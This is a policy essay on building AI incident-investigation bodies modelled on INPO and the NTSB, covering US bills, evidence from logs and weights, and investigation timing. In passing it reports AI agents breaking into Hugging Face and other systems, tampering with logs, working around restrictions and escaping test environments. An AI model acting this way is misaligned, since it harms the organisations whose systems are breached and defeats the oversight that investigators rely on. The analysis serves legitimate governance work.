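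Developers have more to hide from one another than utilities do. A maintenance manager whom INPO borrows to review another utility's plant learns little that would help a competitor, but a Google engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model could learn a great deal. Thomas would therefore use permanent staff for inspections and limit borrowed employees to the committees that draft rules. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year. At that rate, INPO's entire budget of about $110 million would pay for roughly 110 of them. Nguyen and colleagues add that a body with early access to every company's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

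Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle for an institute that shares lessons than for one that sets rules. Competitors who agree to delay their products risk a lawsuit, and exchanging accounts of a security failure is easier to defend. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety work from antitrust law. He suggests that until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with its own protection from antitrust claims.

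Firms outside the organization are the hardest to cover. Thomas would make foreign developers follow the rules without letting them vote, partly because their staff could not get security clearances. The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may not want to comply, so he would make the American companies that deploy these models responsible for compliance and keep a public register of models that have passed tests. That might keep some dangerous models out of large companies, but it would not produce many lessons. The maker of a downloaded model has no logs of what it does on other people's computers, and the people who run it may not know enough to recognise a fault.

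### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), makes the fullest case for learning from older industries. It draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and bases on them five recommendations for industry groups such as the Forum and two for national regulators. It concludes that voluntary safety programmes can play an important part in governing AI because they use the companies' own expertise and resources.

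Simpson and colleagues argue plausibly that industry groups can contribute something regulators would find hard to supply. INPO, for example, uses working plant managers as inspectors. But their stronger claim, that such groups are "key to improving safety outcomes" in both fields, goes beyond the evidence on INPO, because nobody has separated its effect from the NRC's.

James Ellis, the former head of INPO, doubted that other industries could copy it, and the secrecy of AI developers is a reason to share his doubt. Thomas criticizes people who hold up nuclear power as a model of control through insurance. He says they forget that the NRC watches the industry closely, and that the industry created INPO only after regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent Three Mile Island.

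Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure whether an AI model is safe. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models soon outgrow the standard tests, and that a certificate is weak evidence about a system that changes after the test. They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead. This makes the comparison with INPO more useful, because INPO mostly judges how people run a plant. Even without a settled science of AI, an institute could check whether monitoring covers internal tests, who receives an alert at night and what happened to the last ten warnings, and OpenAI would have done badly on such a check in June 2026.

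Fukushima shows the limit of this approach, because WANO's reviewers had not questioned the plant's design. An AI institute that examined only working practices could likewise give a good grade to a company whose model had a dangerous tendency that nobody had tested for.

### Bills that investigate and bills that test

Senator Markey's bill, which includes subpoena power, is the clearest attempt at an NTSB for AI. The bipartisan bill of November 2026 would create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents, and DiMolfetta reports that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use. Covering both fields would give the board steadier work than covering AI alone. A statute would also protect the board from having its members dismissed by memo, as happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board. To improve much on that board's investigations, the new one would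 need the power to demand evidence and a rule against company employees voting on the findings.

One of Senator Warner's two bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would set up an AI Safety Board. On 29 September, the day of the accord, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request, and Warner's office said Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the same day that wider talks between the parties had stalled. Negotiators had been working on a draft that described a regulator. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

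Warner's other bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, has been with the Senate's commerce committee since July, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026). It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. Under the U.S. Senate text, the board would work out how to identify dangerous capabilities and write best practices. Some of its members could come from AI companies. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency their models, including the weights, 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day.

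The bill does provide for a little investigation. NIST would run a database of incidents that companies and others report voluntarily, and its director would have to identify causal factors for each one. But the director would have to rely on whatever people chose to send, and consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. Warner would compel companies to hand over a model's weights before release, but not after an accident.

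The most detailed proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those above set levels of revenue and AI spending would also need a yearly independent audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation.

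Under the licensing rules, a verification organisation must lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This gives an assessor who suspects a fault a strong reason to write it down. INPO raised Peach Bottom's grade less than six months before the NRC closed the plant. Under a rule like this, INPO would have had to show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

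The bill is weaker on learning from failures. It would require reports within 72 hours of a critical safety incident, including loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. But according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, a report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Commerce Department official who receives it would have no power to subpoena witnesses or demand documents. The bill would also send some reports to state attorneys general on request, so a company would be reporting to people who might sue it.

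That official, a new under secretary, would serve without a fixed term, Senate confirmation or dedicated funding. The Chemical Safety Board's history suggests that such an office would be vulnerable. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for 90. The bill would also replace parts of the state laws on reporting and audits.

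The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the day after the FRONTIER Act reached its final draft, focuses on emergencies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to act against a system that could cause catastrophic harm (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Companies would also have to report incidents and build the means to slow or stop their models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). An investigator would want any such order to require the company to save the model and its logs before switching anything off.

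Another bill would have developers report dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents to the commerce secretary, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office. A further bill would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

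| Bill | Sponsors | What it would mainly create | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investigation board | Markey | Five-member board with subpoena power | Investigate |
| Cyber and AI review board | Bipartisan group | Statutory successor to the cyber board | Investigate |
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner | AI Risk Board; voluntary incident database | Design tests, collect reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Commerce under secretary; licensed verifiers | License, audit, collect reports, suspend models |
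| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Emergency powers for Homeland Security | Stop models, collect reports |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran | Reports to the commerce secretary | Collect reports |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Energy Department testing programme | Test |

Congress may also investigate companies itself. According to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, House Democrats plan to do so and to push for new rules, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws. Geller (2026), in *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress*, expects the new Democratic majority to have many opportunities to scrutinize companies. A committee can subpoena documents, but its members are looking for someone to blame and may lose interest after the hearing.

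### Would the NTSB's conditions hold?

The NTSB's party system would suit some AI incidents. After the breach of Hugging Face, a board could have invited both companies to supply experts, and each would have had a reason to correct the other. The system would work less well for incidents inside one company. When Anthropic's model submitted forms to government websites, the agencies knew only that they had received a form. Anthropic had nearly all the evidence, so a board would have needed independent experts to question its account. METR's assessors could do that job if their agreements allowed them to work for a public investigator.

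An AI board would have trouble publishing its evidence as freely as the NTSB does, because a full log of how agents broke into a company would also show others how to do it. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for safety tests: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A board could use the same levels for accidents and publish an account of what failed and why, but outsiders would have to take more of its reasoning on trust.

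The board would also need someone to answer its recommendations. AI has no equivalent of the FAA, so the board would send most of them to companies, as the Chemical Safety Board does. A law could require AI developers to answer in writing within 90 days, while leaving them free to reject the recommendations.

A law would also have to keep the board's conclusions out of suits for damages, as federal law does for the NTSB's. Otherwise, OpenAI's lawyers, who already face California's suit, would have good reason to keep its engineers from talking to any investigator who planned to publish.

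### Logs, weights and training records

Investigators of an AI failure would rely on three main kinds of evidence: logs, model weights and training records. Logs record what a model received, what it wrote and which commands it ran, and often include its written reasoning about what to do. Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training records show which data the model learned from, which behaviour its developer rewarded, and how earlier versions behaved.

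The developer usually holds all three. They are easier to copy than an aircraft engine, but much easier to delete or change. Developers regularly replace their models, so an investigator who arrives a month late may need a version that nobody uses any more. The AI system may also interfere with the evidence, as OpenAI's agents tried to do by tampering with logs.

Someone investigating an AI incident would have one advantage over the NTSB, which cannot rerun a crash. With the right version of a model and complete logs, an investigator can put the model back in the same situation and watch what it does. The result will often differ from the original incident, because models normally choose their words partly at random. Even when a developer turns that randomness off, small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can change the output. In a long task, one different command early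 on can lead the model to act very differently from then on.

A replay also has to match the original surroundings. To replay the visa application case, an investigator would need the same broken practice form and a convincing copy of the State Department's website, so that the model would not file more applications on the real one. The July breach would be harder to replay, because each agent could react to what others had posted on the message board.

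Investigators would therefore have to measure how often a failure happens instead of expecting to reproduce it on demand. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment once in every 1,000 runs. An investigator who replays the test 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the failure, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the tasks are long and the models expensive, that many runs would cost a public board a lot of money.

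An investigator can also look for a cause by repeating a run and changing one thing at a time. The tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up only 22 percent of the hacking test but nearly all of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This suggests that impossible tasks encouraged the misbehaviour. An investigator could test this directly by replacing them with solvable ones and counting how many agents still broke the rules.

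It is much harder to explain why the model responded to frustration that way. Boeing's drawings showed where the four bolts missing from the Alaska Airlines jet belonged and what they were for. Nobody designs a model's individual weights or knows in advance what each one does, and a behaviour may depend on many of them. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern of activity inside a model that accompanies a behaviour, then suppress the pattern and see whether the behaviour stops. This test provides better evidence than asking the model, whose explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong.

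Even a successful experiment of this kind does not show how the pattern got there. The most direct test would be to train the model again without the suspected data or reward. But the most advanced models cost billions of dollars in computing power, according to Thomas, so investigators would have to experiment on smaller models and hope that the result applied to the larger ones. "Persistence", Anthropic's word for what went wrong in most of its October cases, is a fair description of the behaviour but, like "pilot error", an incomplete explanation.

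Aviation investigators moved beyond "pilot error" largely by studying the organisations around the pilot, and an AI board could do the same without waiting for a better science of models. It could use interviews and emails to find out why nobody had switched on OpenAI's monitoring or followed up the warning in May. Every copy of a model has the same faults, so a repair can reach all its users at once, but the next model may have different faults. Findings about the company would probably stay useful for longer, because a habit of ignoring alerts can outlast several models.

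The table sets INPO and the NTSB beside the closest things AI had to them in early December 2026.

| | INPO | Nearest AI counterparts | NTSB | Nearest AI counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Operator institute | Frontier Model Forum; embedded assessors | Investigation board | Invited investigators, such as METR and Redwood; Markey's proposed board |
| Who takes part | Every US nuclear operator | Companies that choose to | Anyone the board needs | Companies that choose to; under Markey's bill, anyone it subpoenas |
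| Access to evidence | Site visits, interviews, operating data | Staff-like access within agreed limits | Legal power to take it | Whatever the company allows; under Markey's bill, subpoenas |
| Publication | Secret grades and reports | Assessors publish, with redactions | Nearly all evidence and findings | Invited investigators publish, with some redactions |
| Response to findings | Members must act on the most serious warnings | Company decides | Transport Department must reply; others may refuse | Company decides |
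| Power behind it | NRC and insurers | Voluntary accord | Federal law | None until Congress passes a bill |

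## Can AI learning bodies be built before a catastrophe?

Only Congress can give an American AI board legal powers like the NTSB's, and it has not passed a bill to create one. The argument for acting now has four premises: the first AI catastrophe may be too large to learn from, a new body takes years to become competent, there are already smaller incidents for it to study, and politicians can find the will to act before a disaster.

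### The case for building early

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The agents he imagines behave as badly as those that broke into Hugging Face but are more capable.

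People could still investigate damage on that scale and learn from it, as they did after Chernobyl. An event would be too large to learn from only if it left nobody able to respond. Some people in the industry fear an event that bad. Conley (2026), in *‘Hit the Brakes’*, reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September because he feared its technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

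Even if Coxon is right, a learning body would help only if smaller failures have the same causes as the large one. The near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977 had nearly the same cause as the accident at Three Mile Island, but Fukushima's operating record contained almost no sign of the tsunami that destroyed it. If the worst AI failure has no smaller version, investigators will have nothing to study beforehand, and testing models before release would be more useful.

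David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also argues that trial and error, which had helped the company thrive, no longer works as AI grows more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wants AI companies to copy the slow planning and layers of backup at nuclear plants. The nuclear industry is a slightly awkward model, since it founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident.

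The evidence is mixed on whether learning bodies take years to become competent. Britain's AI institute hired more than 30 technical researchers in less than a year, and INPO had teams ready for trial evaluations within a year of Three Mile Island. But some of INPO's members challenged it for five years, and most of the improvement in US reactors' output came in INPO's second decade.

Agreeing on definitions and methods can take even longer than hiring staff. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examines a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June. She points out that the plan depends on certified assessors and on ways of measuring loss of control, neither of which exists yet. She compares it with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed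 it, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

The premise about smaller incidents has the best support. Besides the cases at Hugging Face and Anthropic, Conley mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into RubyGems, an online coding service, months earlier, and that Meta has reported autonomous attacks by its own agents. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* adds that an AI system hacked a government healthcare website in Australia.

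Amodei thinks these incidents are worth studying. Researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the models of 2023, which could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He also wants every developer to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. INPO demands much the same of its members after a serious event at another plant, but it also sends evaluators to check.

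The remaining premise concerns political will. Bhardwaj thinks AI companies could regulate themselves before a disaster because they know they are hostages of one another. Rees used that phrase to mean that an accident at one utility would hurt the rest, which gave the utilities a reason to inspect each other. But Bhardwaj uses it to mean that a reckless AI company puts pressure on its rivals to be reckless too. That pressure lowers standards unless someone outside the industry resists it.

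### The case for waiting

Amodei has also made one of the best arguments for waiting. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why Anthropic did not push for strict rules in 2023 and 2024. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Amodei thought that a law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules like the FAA's.

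This argument is stronger against an early regulator than against an early learning body. A regulator must decide what to forbid, while a learning body can start with an event and investigate what caused it. But someone still has to define which events companies must report, and an early definition can be wrong. California's 2025 definition did not cover the best-known AI incident of the following year.

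Such mistakes can last. Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that new institutions are hard to change and that early choices about them constrain later policy. She adds that deciding not to create an institution also has lasting effects, and that governments facing sudden change often turn to existing laws and bodies. In 2026 those bodies included the state attorneys general, who were looking for violations of the law. The United States took 48 years and several reorganisations to correct its first design for investigating air crashes.

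AI developers might also capture the new body. Khan warns that an institution free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which here would be the developers. She recommends public consultation and published reasons for each change to binding rules.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a harsher case against embedded assessors. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an assessor who works alongside its staff, doing similar work for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. He thinks examiners can work inside banks because the government requires the banks to accept them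 and can impose severe fines.

Amodei accepts part of this, since he asks governments to require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators. Such a law would stop a company from sending the evaluators away, but it would not close the gap in pay. INPO has managed with staff on loan from the companies it inspects, but it is backed by the NRC and the insurers. An AI body would be much easier to capture if its staff hoped to work for the developers and no regulator backed it.

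Bodies created before anyone has died often get only the power to advise. Britain's air accident investigators gained stronger powers only after hundreds of deaths. A weak body could do harm if politicians treated it as a substitute for law. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders called the companies' proposals "not enough", and Representative Ro Khanna wants mandatory liability and criminal penalties. Amodei replies that he wants law as well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on these points. Voluntary commitments could still make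 Congress feel less need to act.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Congress responded quickly to the breach of Hugging Face. Members introduced two bills within two days of OpenAI's admission in July, and by September senators were negotiating a larger one. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce the larger bill as early as the following week.

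Three senators led the talks: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They disagreed mainly about who would run the safety tests, according to Stan. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

The momentum lasted less than three weeks. On 15 September, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three Senate proposals, including Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and reported that senators expected none of them to advance. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that President Trump still opposed regulation. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before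 the November elections was "essentially shut". By 29 September the main talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold thought it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the elections.

The companies signed the White House accord later that day, so the signing cannot have caused the stall. Senators may have known the accord was coming, but the president's opposition and the approaching election are enough to explain the stall.

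Companies and the executive branch did much more. OpenAI extended its monitoring, and both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted embedded assessors. Three federal agencies wrote guidance on control incidents and near misses, and six companies promised to hire outside auditors. According to Constantin, OpenAI also shelved the launch of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

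These changes came within five months of OpenAI's admission, but no federal law protects any of them. A company can dismiss its assessors, and a president can abandon a task force or a hotline. US utilities announced a permanent institute within three months of Three Mile Island, but AI companies have announced nothing like it.

The breach did not cause all of this activity, either. The White House issued an executive order on AI in early June, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft AI law the same week. The first of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down is that AI has been speeding up its own development. The breach probably mattered most to the changes that closely match what went wrong, such as OpenAI's monitoring and the guidance on control incidents.

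The incidents of 2026 were weak focusing events. They put the problem on the political agenda and persuaded companies and officials to act, but did not produce a law or a permanent investigator. Amodei concedes that the breach is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The day before he published his essay, Trump dismissed the industry's warnings, telling a reporter, "It's going to be fine."

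### An investigation at aviation's speed

Even a board with full powers might report too late. The table compares the investigation of the Potomac collision with the number of Claude models Anthropic released over the same period. The model count is based on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of current and retired models. Fable and Mythos models with the same version number count as one because they share an underlying model.

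| Date | Stage of the collision case | Days since the collision | Claude models released since the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2025 | FAA closes part of the helicopter route, after urgent recommendations | 44 | 1 |
| 27 January 2026 | NTSB approves its final findings | 363 | 7 |
| 14 September 2026 | NTSB rejects 11 of the FAA's 33 answers | 593 | 16 |
| 7 December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree on a bill | 677 | 20 |

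Anthropic released a model about every 52 days in the year before the NTSB's final findings, and about every 26 days between those findings and September, when the FAA's answers were rejected. Some of these models were small or only modestly improved, so the count overstates how much the technology changed, but it also leaves out other companies' models.

Anthropic's best model at the time of the collision was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company retired that model in October 2025, three months before the NTSB finished its investigation. By September 2026, Anthropic had also retired four of the seven models it had released during the investigation. If one of those models had caused an accident, a board could probably still have examined it, because Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models. But a repair to that model would have come too late to help anyone.

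Aviation can use late findings because airports and aircraft last for decades. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026, nearly 22 months after the collision, the National Academies warned of continuing risks at the same airport and called for stronger safety oversight. That advice is still useful because aircraft still use the airport.

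A late AI investigation could still correct a company's habits and some of its training methods. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models worked around restrictions when they could not finish a task. A fault that appears at two companies probably comes from something common in how developers train models, and later models may well have it too. A report explaining the cause could still help the developers of those models, even if it came out a year later.

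The Hugging Face case suggests that deadlines should depend on the question being investigated. OpenAI and its invited investigators published detailed accounts of the agents' behaviour 36 days after the company admitted the breach. At that point, OpenAI was still reviewing why nobody had acted on the warning in May. That question will probably take the longest to answer, but findings about a company's habits also stay useful longer than other findings.

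### Faster findings or slower models

The NTSB's urgent recommendations show how a board can report in time. The agency published them 41 days after the collision, when it knew that the helicopter route was dangerous but had not explained why the FAA had left it open. An AI board could likewise publish recommendations once it knew how agents had escaped from a test. Early findings are more likely to be wrong, though, and the NTSB's might have been without the helicopter's cockpit recording. In its early recommendations, a board should therefore ask for precautions that a company can reverse, such as cutting off a test's internet access.

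Standing access would save time at the start of an investigation, because an embedded assessor would already know how the company's systems worked. The outside investigators at OpenAI had six days on the premises, and they must have spent some of that time learning this. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents and to examine how companies train their models, as well as the finished models. Karpf's objections apply here too, because assessors who already know the staff may find it harder to blame them.

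AI could also do some of the investigating. In the Hugging Face case, other AI systems could have read the agents' messages and commands much faster than three people could. But a model might overlook a fault it shares with the agents it is studying. Investigators could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and checking samples by hand. They would still have to interview the people who missed the warning, and AI would not make those people more willing to talk.

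Amodei's more ambitious remedy is to slow the technology down. In September he proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm they had done so. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time well. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

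In November he set out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems, and pacing the most advanced models. The evaluators would do some of an investigation board's work, but the principles don't include a separate public body to investigate accidents.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said they agreed with the September essay. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Sanders wants the industry to stop rather than slow down, and compares it to a car racing towards a cliff. Amodei replies that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might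 build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's effort to lead the field encourages others to race, and that the safety standards it hopes they will copy are "woefully inadequate".

Even if AI companies released models half as often, a year-long accident investigation would still finish several models behind. At the rate of early to mid-2026, Anthropic would release about 14 models during the investigation, and at half that rate about seven. If investigators instead published their first findings after 41 days, as the NTSB did, they would be only one or two models behind even without a slowdown. This does not refute Amodei, who wants the extra time mainly for making models safe. But a board designed for AI should work on faster reports whether or not the industry slows down.

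### A body with a trigger

Congress could also compromise by creating a small body now and specifying in law an event that would give it stronger powers. Amodei comes close to this idea in his June essay, where he recommends policies for the dangers emerging today and foundations for a faster response to new ones. But he was writing about regulation and did not propose a specific trigger for an investigator.

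At first, such a body might have a few dozen staff, several years of funding and the right to receive reports of near misses. From the day the law took effect, developers would have to preserve logs and model weights after an incident, because the body could not later obtain evidence that a company had deleted. After the trigger, the body could summon witnesses and inspect a company's systems, and it would have a larger budget. This would partly answer Stix's concern, since the staff could learn from small incidents which categories were wrong before the body gained its full powers.

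The trigger would be hard to choose. If it were as high as the threshold in the early version of New York's law, the body would get its powers only after a disaster. A better trigger might be an AI agent breaking into another organisation's computers without being instructed to. The breach of Hugging Face would have met that test with nobody hurt. But companies would have a strong reason not to report such events, so victims and outside researchers should be able to report them too. The law should also make the new powers automatic, because a president who opposed regulation could decline to declare that the trigger had been met.

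The Chemical Safety Board went seven years without money, which is a discouraging precedent. Its statute still helped, because its supporters eventually needed only an appropriation from Congress instead of a new law. But nobody used those years to hire investigators or learn how to study a chemical accident, which was the slow part of the work. An AI law would have to fund the new body's first few years itself, and prevent the White House from using that money to shut the body down.

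The board's reporting rule took far longer to arrive than its funding, coming 30 years after Congress required it. If an AI body's extra powers depended on a reporting rule that it had to write itself, a similar delay could leave it without those powers for decades. Congress could avoid this by putting a working definition in the statute and letting the body revise it after public consultation.

Khan sees a related danger in proposals to replace state AI laws with a federal law. If Congress cancels the state rules before the federal system can operate, neither will work in the meantime. California's law has gaps, but it is already in force. If Congress immediately replaced it with a new federal body, and that body waited as long for funding as the Chemical Safety Board did, AI companies could go seven years without having to report a serious incident to any American regulator.
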